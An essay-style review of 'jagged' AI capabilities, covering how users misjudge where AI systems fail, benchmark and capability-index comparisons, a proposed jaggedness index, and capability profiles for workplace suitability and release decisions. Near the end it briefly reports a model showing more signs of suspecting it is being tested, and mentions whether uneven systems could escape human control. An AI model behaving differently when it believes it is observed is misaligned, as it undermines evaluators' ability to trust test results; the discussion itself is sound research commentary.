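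A single answer may be too little to change someone's general impression of a system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 Americans more experience with what looked like one AI assistant, which they used to find grammar mistakes, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Participants did ten examples of each task, in an order that varied between people, and saw the correct answer every time.

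Participants carried over some of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. Someone who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than another participant did at the end of one task expected 3 to 4 points more from it on the next. Some of this may reflect temperament, since optimists will give high ratings throughout, and people who trusted automation more in general also began with higher expectations. But the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted expectations for the next, when the analysis left out participants' own ratings of that accuracy. Temperament cannot explain this second result, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks.

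Biswas and colleagues' participants also learned slowly within each task, changing their expectations about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. Suppose a user expects the assistant to be right 70 per cent of the time, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten observed answers. If only three of the next ten answers are right, the user's expectation should fall to 50 per cent under Bayes' rule. A user who learned as slowly as the participants would end at about 60 per cent, twice the true figure of 30.

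That estimate of half may be too low. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave their first expectations by asking how far one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Careless replies to such an odd question would make participants seem to learn more slowly than they did.

Users can also learn slowly because of how they explain failures. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser and interviewed them. When Copilot did not find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own wording. Someone who thinks a better request would have worked has no reason to think less of the system. Seymour and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people treated AI as a unified intelligence even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

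### What a wrong guess costs

A more capable AI system can serve its users worse if it leads them to use it for tasks it does badly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The other also answers every arithmetic question correctly, along with every question about multivariable calculus, but gets every question about simpler, single-variable calculus wrong. A user who sees the second system do advanced calculus will probably trust it with all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas a user who gives the first system only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

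The second user still gets more right answers, so whether the better system does harm depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Vafa and colleagues therefore scored eight systems of the time under different assumptions about how serious errors are. GPT-4, the strongest, matched people's expectations best when a user relied on any answer that seemed more than 50 per cent likely to be right. It matched them worst when the user required 99 per cent.

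That second result is weak. When wrong answers are penalised so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a system's wrong answers. The eight systems scored between 0.379 and 0.392, which means people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in the wrong answers of every system. The researchers used only 500 pairs of questions and estimated people's beliefs with their language model, so chance could easily have put GPT-4 last.

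Better-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. As Dreyfuss and Raux summarise it, access to GPT-4 made these highly trained people less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it, but greatly improved their work on other realistic tasks that seemed similar. The experiment shows that professional training is not enough to predict where an unfamiliar system will fail, though GPT-4 is long out of date and the results don't show which tasks are beyond AI now.

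In later studies, Dreyfuss and Raux attribute such misjudgements to beliefs about task difficulty, and Biswas and colleagues attribute them to impressions carried over from other tasks.

### A system that is good on average but unpredictable in detail

The economist Joshua Gans asks what a sensible user should do with a system whose average quality is known but whose weak spots are not. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer drifts at random from one end of the line to the other, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI has the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line. Between two of these points it fills in an answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. The expected squared error is

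(distance to the point on the left × distance to the point on the right) / length of the gap

This is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

The main result arises because long gaps contain more tasks than short ones. Gans compares the system to a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. If there are λ points per unit of length, the average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

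A test with one question from each gap would make the system look twice as good as it seems to its users. This difference comes from how people choose the test questions, and using a random sample of users' real tasks would avoid it.

A user who can see the gaps can use the system only where it is reliable, but one who cannot should rely on it only if the average error is below what they can tolerate. If their tolerance exactly equals the average error, relying on the system blindly is worth nothing. Gans's formulas imply that if this same user could see the gaps, they would use the system for about 61 per cent of tasks and get about a third of the value of a perfect system.

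Gans represents a larger or better-trained system as one with more points. Doubling the number of points halves the gaps on average, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the short ones, so in his terms the system remains equally jagged. This follows from his assumption that the new points are scattered as randomly as the old ones. But the size of the errors matters more to users than jaggedness does, and errors shrink as the gaps do. With ten times as many points, the user in the last example would find errors above their tolerance in fewer than 1 task in 40,000.

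The model also describes how people learn from using a system. Each answer a user checks is evidence of how reliable the system is on similar tasks, but it is weak evidence about very different ones. Someone who processes invoices in a standard layout can soon learn where mistakes occur, while someone who does open-ended research learns slowly because the tasks differ in so many ways that few resemble one already checked.

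A cautious user also stops trying tasks on which the system has failed. If a new version can do those tasks, the user won't find out or benefit until they try them again. Gans calls this the abstention trap. He assumes a new version is never worse at anything. If updates can break things that used to work, some of the user's caution is justified, but they will still miss improvements.

The user Gans describes generalises only to similar tasks, while someone who follows the ability model generalises to a whole subject. The two accounts can still lead to the same result, because a manager who gave up on AI after an early failure gets no new evidence under either.

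### When generalising is reasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because human difficulty may be a sensible guide to AI for someone who has no better one, and a typical user cannot know what a system's training covered. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would eventually hold fewer false beliefs, but would learn more slowly and might miss useful tools in the meantime. Which approach is better depends on how closely the AI's results follow human difficulty. ChatGPT's results on these school problems in 2023 did not follow it at all, but that may not be true of other systems or subjects.

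A similar defence applies to carrying an impression from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational standard, which is right only if a system's accuracy on one task does not help predict its accuracy on another. Participants could not have known that the researchers had set the accuracy figures separately. Measured in standard deviations, participants carried over about a third of their belief. As with guesses about a person's unseen abilities, that would be about right if accuracy on such tasks correlated at roughly 0.3 across AI systems.

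A correlation across AI systems does not justify assuming that AI finds the same tasks easy or hard as people do. Suppose three systems solve 60, 75 and 90 per cent of mathematics problems and the same percentages of legal problems. The correlation is perfect, so a buyer who knows which system is best at mathematics also knows which is best at law. But all three might fail the same counting question that any child could answer. The buyer can use the correlation to choose a system, but not to decide which tasks to give it.

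### Too much trust and too little

People who project human difficulty onto an AI system can overrate it on some tasks and underrate it on others. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to do better than it did on problems that people find easy, and worse than it did on problems that people find hard. Early experience can also raise or lower people's overall impression of a system. Seymour and colleagues cite research in which people generally overestimated AI systems compared with themselves, but underestimated a system after first seeing its weaknesses.

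Experts may also underrate progress because they focus on the flaws that remain. As a system improves, its mistakes become rarer and more surprising, and people who work with it all day spend their time correcting them. A programmer whose AI used to fail at 30 tasks in 100 and now fails at 3 may complain about it as much as before. If so, the programmer will underestimate how much the AI has improved and expect too little of it in future. This is an opinion based on personal experience, and none of the experiments described above tested it.

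One reason to take it seriously is that, in the ability model, someone who projects treats a failure on an easy task as very strong evidence of low ability, so one silly mistake can outweigh an impressive success. But experts who dwell on flaws may be right about what matters. If the programmer cannot tell in advance which 3 tasks will fail, and a failure would cause serious problems, someone still has to check all 100 tasks.

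None of these experiments used a current AI system. People's predictions about ChatGPT 3.5 show how they reason, but their errors about a much stronger system could be larger or smaller. If a system rarely fails at anything, people can overrate it less on easy tasks and underrate it more on hard ones.

### Framing and reliability cues

Among these studies, only the black-box experiment directly tested a remedy. It suggests that a company can reduce projection by making its AI seem less like a person. But human-like features also make people trust a system more, which gives companies a reason to keep them. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and covered two kinds of math problem, so it doesn't show whether a plain name and logo would still help someone who talks to a fluent chatbot every day.

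Another remedy is to tell users how reliable a system is on their current task. Biswas and colleagues suggest giving a separate reliability figure for each kind of task. They also suggest using different screens for different kinds of work, so that users are less likely to carry an impression over from one to another. Dreyfuss and Raux think simple warnings about where a system tends to fail could help. Neither team tested these ideas.

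Gans's model gives a reason to expect some benefit, because users who know where a system's gaps are gain from it even if it would otherwise be useless to them. The model also implies that the benefit shrinks as the signal becomes less accurate. A system that expresses high confidence in its wrong answers would not help users avoid them.

The figures also need enough evidence behind them. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a message telling the user that 8 of 10 factual answers in a session were correct. If those ten answers are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. A company that has checked 1,000 answers of the same kind and found 800 correct can give a range of about 78 to 82 per cent. Users must still judge whether their own task is of that kind, and human ideas of similarity may mislead them here too.

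## How to describe and compare AI systems with uneven abilities

Users can only learn where an AI system fails if someone has measured its abilities and described them well. Even a good description soon goes out of date, because the weaknesses change as new systems replace old ones.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried out Claude Fable 5.2, a new AI model from Anthropic, and asked whether it was an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used the term to mean an AI that can match most human experts at most kinds of intellectual computer work, and he concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there.

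Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Fable learned how the keyboard worked by reading the code of the apps that control it, and wrote six playable games on the first try. It also produced a study of company registration fees that seemed to him, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. When he wanted a website about a famously hard poetry course, Fable made an accurate but joyless one, and then a childish game. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he complained.

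In April 2025, Mollick described systems that were superhuman at some tasks and so unreliable at others that people often needed expertise to tell which were which (quoted in Willison, 2025). He now says the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. He also admits that he can't always tell a gap in the AI's taste from his own failure to say what he wanted.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, give more precise results, but people can easily misread them. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the commentator thezvi, lists more than 20 for Fable 5.2. The model scored 97.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with its provider's supporting software (79 per cent with the standard software), but only 7.2 per cent on the Legal Agent Benchmark. The difference doesn't show how much worse Fable is at law than at puzzles, because some tests are much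 stricter than others. On what appears to be a version of the same legal test, any submission with a serious factual error scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November, passed that version at more than twice Fable's rate.

Astra is uneven in a different way. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi argues that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company has more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

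Some poor results may not reflect a lack of ability. Fable did badly on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a business. It paid 40 per cent more for stock and had trouble with memory. But it also took few financial risks and treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as possible traps, so it might run a real business differently.

Other weaknesses have shrunk quickly, including handling objects, which people have long thought AI does badly. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. It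 is out of date to say in general that AI can't handle objects, though sorting parts is much easier than repairing a sink.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, the leading models earned an average of 65 per cent of the marks on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can make AI look closer to doing real jobs than it is. Benchmark designers often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones, without checking how people do. They also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train models for the benchmark.

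### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a system is by comparison with people. For each task, they turn the system's result into a standard score, with people as the comparison group. They cap this score, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

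J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N ]

Here zᵢ is the capped score on task i, z̄ is the average of these scores and N is the number of tasks. J is 0 if the system's score relative to people is the same on every task, and with this cap J can't exceed 3.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the index with two of the company's older models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
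| Mathematics contest (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8) | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
| Average standard score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores. Candidate U, with +2 in mathematics and −1 in writing, has a J of 1.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost the same scores. Candidate F, with +0.6 in both, has a J of 0. Most people are between these two. If two abilities correlate at 0.6, the average person's J is about 0.36, and about 1 person in 24 has a J of at least 0.91. So Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness on these two tasks would be unusual in a person, but not extraordinary.

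The index depends heavily on which people the researchers compare the system with. The contestants here are strong young mathematicians, while the visual puzzle scores come from a broader group. Compared with adults in general, both models would presumably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their J values would be 2.01 and 1.26.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the researchers added eight more tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as in mathematics, its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, although the model would be the same. The maximum marks matter too. The contest has 15 questions, so a perfect paper earns a standard score of 2.50, while a perfect score on the puzzles earns only 1.57. A system that made no mistakes on either test would still have a J of 0.47. Some of the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 may have occurred because Gemini 3 Pro was close to full marks in mathematics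 and had more room to improve at the puzzles.

J also doesn't show where a system is strong or weak. A system that matches the average person on nine tasks has a J of 0.9 whether it scores +3 on the tenth, a remarkable talent, or −3, a serious defect. The cap also hides differences above it, which will become a bigger problem as systems improve. A system that is at least 3 standard deviations above the average person at everything has a J of 0, even if it is barely above the cap in writing and far beyond any human in mathematics.

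Morris and colleagues recognise that one number loses detail, and they also propose publishing a system's whole profile of abilities. Someone then has to decide which abilities to list. Theories of human cognition offer a manageable 10 to 20 broad abilities, but may leave out abilities that AI systems have and people don't. Practical skills mean more to users, but one European list of them has about 14,000 entries.

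### The case for a single scale

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Researchers can build such an index with the ability model that examiners use, treating each system as a candidate and each benchmark as a task. They can then compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

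A single scale works well only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and they largely do. In thezvi's list, Fable 5.2 was ahead of the best earlier Claude model on 17 of the 21 benchmarks that allow a comparison. There seems to be something like a general factor across AI models. As with people, a general factor doesn't prove that a single capacity causes all the scores. New models usually have more computing power and better training, which could raise many separate abilities at once.

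The correlations also depend on which systems one includes. Suppose that overall level has a standard deviation of 20 points among all the models of the past few years, and that a model's score in any one field typically differs from its overall level by 2.5 points. Scores in two fields then correlate at 0.98. Among the leading models of a single month, overall level might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation would be 0.39. Correlations between people's abilities are lower within an employer's shortlist for the same reason.

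The index is therefore good at separating this year's models from last year's, but less useful for choosing between close rivals. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable led by 167 to 164. A firm choosing a model for programming would therefore have reason to prefer Fable, despite its lower overall score. Epoch's scores can also shift by as much as the 2-point overall gap. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, 2 points above Lee's figure, although GPT-6 Astra was still ahead.

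A deeper objection is that an index can include only what someone can mark. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026) argues that psychologists keep finding a general factor because they test only problems with verifiable answers, and that solving these has nothing to do with handling vague questions such as how to live a good life. The point about testing is a fair warning about benchmarks, but the claim that the two abilities are unrelated is too strong, because an ability that is hard to mark may still correlate with ones that are easy to mark. Mollick praised the twist ending of a short film that Fable made entirely in code, and judged the film to be at the level of a human expert.

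### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale altogether. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general when it works for more goals in more environments. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different figure. The same problem arose with F and U, whose ranking depended on the weights.

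Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people expecting human-like AI to arrive before superhuman AI may be caught off guard.

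Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one silly mistake nor one impressive result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a system has broad ability. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition system mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute critics' claim that such errors prove the systems understand nothing. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

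This seems right about single results, though a mistake is still some evidence if systems that make it also tend to do worse at other things. The argument about weights is weaker. Nobody can weight every conceivable goal, but when scores are strongly and positively correlated, most reasonable sets of weights put systems in nearly the same order. The argument is stronger for comparisons between AI systems and people.

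A definition of AGI can use a profile of abilities instead of a single scale. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on domains of human cognition such as reasoning, memory and knowledge. Such a definition still needs a rule for deciding from the profile whether a system counts as AGI, and an average would again hide the system's weaknesses. Morris and colleagues instead judge a system's progress towards AGI by its floor, the level it reaches across all its abilities. In their two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is half a standard deviation above people's, but its floor is one standard deviation below.

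### How both views can be right

A single scale can rank AI models accurately even when every model differs from people in its pattern of abilities. Suppose three models have overall levels of 0, 1 and 2, and each scores 1.5 points above its level in mathematics and 1.5 points below it on visual puzzles. Scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly across the models, so a single number ranks them without error. Yet each model has a gap of 3 points between its two scores, which gives it a J of 1.5. This gap doesn't affect the correlation, because calculating a correlation involves subtracting the models' average score on each task.

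There is some evidence that real models resemble this example. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated eight capabilities for six fairly old models from Google and OpenAI. The models differed in overall level, but their profiles had very similar shapes. They were generally strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects. The two strongest models were ahead of the others mainly in planning and in combining information.

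The similar shapes may come from similar training. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI progresses fastest where training data is plentiful and success can be measured clearly. Text on the internet records what people concluded, but seldom how they noticed they were going wrong. If companies train on much the same text and aim at much the same benchmarks, their models should share many gaps. This would fit Mollick's finding that Fable didn't notice its own problems, though one user's experience is weak support.

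Prunty and colleagues found that the six models resembled one another, but they did not test people, so their study does not show how far the models differed from humans. Six models from two companies are also too few to establish a general rule.

### Choosing a summary for the decision

The next table shows three imaginary systems, with standard scores relative to professionals. The job requires planning, writing and checking one's own work, with nobody to make up for a system's weaknesses. A serious cyberattack requires both hacking and planning.

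| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Planning | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Writing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checking | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of all four | **1.5** | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Weakest ability needed for the job | 0.5 | **1** | −1 |
| Weaker of hacking and planning | 0 | −1 | **2** |
| Jaggedness index | 1.27 | 0.87 | 1.30 |

A is the best assistant for someone who will use all four abilities about equally. B is the best choice for the whole job, although it has the lowest average. C is the most dangerous, although its average is only half of A's. The jaggedness index doesn't help with any of these decisions and is nearly the same for A and C.

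When a system's weakest ability limits how well it does a job, its progress can seem sudden. If A's developer raised its checking score from 0.5 to 2.5, A's average would rise by only 0.5, but its score for the job would rise by 2. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) calls such weaknesses bottlenecks and argues that even very capable AI can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at one critical part.

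People can also remove a bottleneck by doing that part of the job themselves. If someone who scores +2 at checking works with A, the team's lowest score is +2, so the team does the job better than B alone. Criminals can do this too, so a skilled planner could do a lot of harm with a system that is good only at hacking. Anyone who assesses danger therefore has to consider which abilities the likely attackers lack.

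### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues have tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a practical method. They compare it to describing a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85 per cent of their attempts, because the percentage does not show how high the bar was.

The researchers collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models rated how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, such as working memory and planning, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed badly, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because difficult questions tended to demand several at once. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand it could handle in each group.

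They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most. The following formula combines the two sets of results into a suitability score:

S = (Σ wₖθₖᵖ)^(1/p)

Here θₖ is the system's level on capability k, wₖ is that capability's share of the points, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, S is an ordinary weighted average. When p is very negative, S is close to the system's level on its weakest capability. Suppose one system has levels of 9 and 1 on two equally important capabilities, and another has 4 and 4. The second scores 4 whatever p is. The first scores 5 when p is 1, but close to 1 when p is very negative. Prunty and colleagues chose a compromise, the geometric mean, which S approaches as p approaches 0.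 It gives the first system a score of 3, so the second ranks higher.

They tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true profiles they knew. It put pairs of systems in the right order of suitability about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But they generated the simulated answers with the same assumptions they used to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method works if those assumptions are true. They have not yet compared the method's scores with how well AI does the work in a real company.

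Among the six real systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and for 17 of them it stayed first at every value of p the researchers tried. A company choosing among these six could have skipped the survey and picked the system with the highest average. Matching is likely to be more useful for choosing between systems at a similar level but with different strengths, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

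Companies may care more about which tasks to give to AI first, and the method is less reliable for that. The scales for different capabilities are not equivalent, so a 4 for working memory may not be as demanding as a 4 for social reasoning. When scores are combined with a geometric mean, making one capability's scale stricter for every system would not change how the systems rank on each task, but it could change how the tasks rank for each system.

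The survey also measured how important each capability was, but not how much of it a task required. Language may be equally important for writing a reminder and drafting a treaty, but the treaty requires far more skill. Employees may overlook capabilities they use without thinking. AI may also do a task differently from a person, so a list of the capabilities a person needs could be wrong for a machine. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a guide to what a company should try out first, not as a substitute for the trial.

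### Release decisions

AI companies already use something like a profile when they decide how to release a model. OpenAI, for example, judges several dangers separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that Astra and the smaller model Sol both reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also says that the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on one coding benchmark, so a single coding score would not have shown the difference in self-improvement.

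A company can also restrict only the dangerous abilities. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all paying subscribers. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Separate thresholds for each ability can miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. Planning an attack with a biological weapon takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so Morris and colleagues argue that a rise in a system's floor may be a warning sign even if no single score stands out. They also suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control because it needs people to fill its gaps. They have not tested either idea, and the second depends on where the gaps are. C, for example, is very uneven, but its poor writing would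 hardly hinder a cyberattack. Testing a system on the whole attack, from planning to execution, would measure the combination directly.

Tests are also less informative if a system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### What "human-level" could mean

Morris and colleagues point out that a system can be human-level on average without being human-like. Someone who calls an AI human-level therefore needs to say which people and which tasks, and whether the claim is about the average or the weakest ability. Otherwise, listeners are likely to assume the system can do everything an ordinary person can, because they project human patterns of ability onto it. Fable 5.2, for example, is far above most people at writing code, about level with "most human experts" on many of Mollick's challenges, and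 below Epoch's standard for its own employees.

How an AI system compares with people can depend on the length of the task, even within a single kind of task. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a system completes 50 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mineault and colleagues put this at 16 hours for an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos. They also estimate that for leading models since GPT-4, tasks completed 80 per cent of the time are about a fifth as long as those completed 50 per cent of the time. For people, they are about a twenty-fifth as long.

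Suppose a person and an AI both complete half of all 16-hour tasks, and that their success rates fall with task length along a standard Weibull curve that fits these ratios. The AI would complete about 87 per cent of 1.6-hour tasks and the person 73 per cent. On 160-hour tasks, the AI would succeed 3 per cent of the time and the person 21 per cent. The two are equal by the usual measure, but an employer should give the AI the short tasks and the person the long ones.
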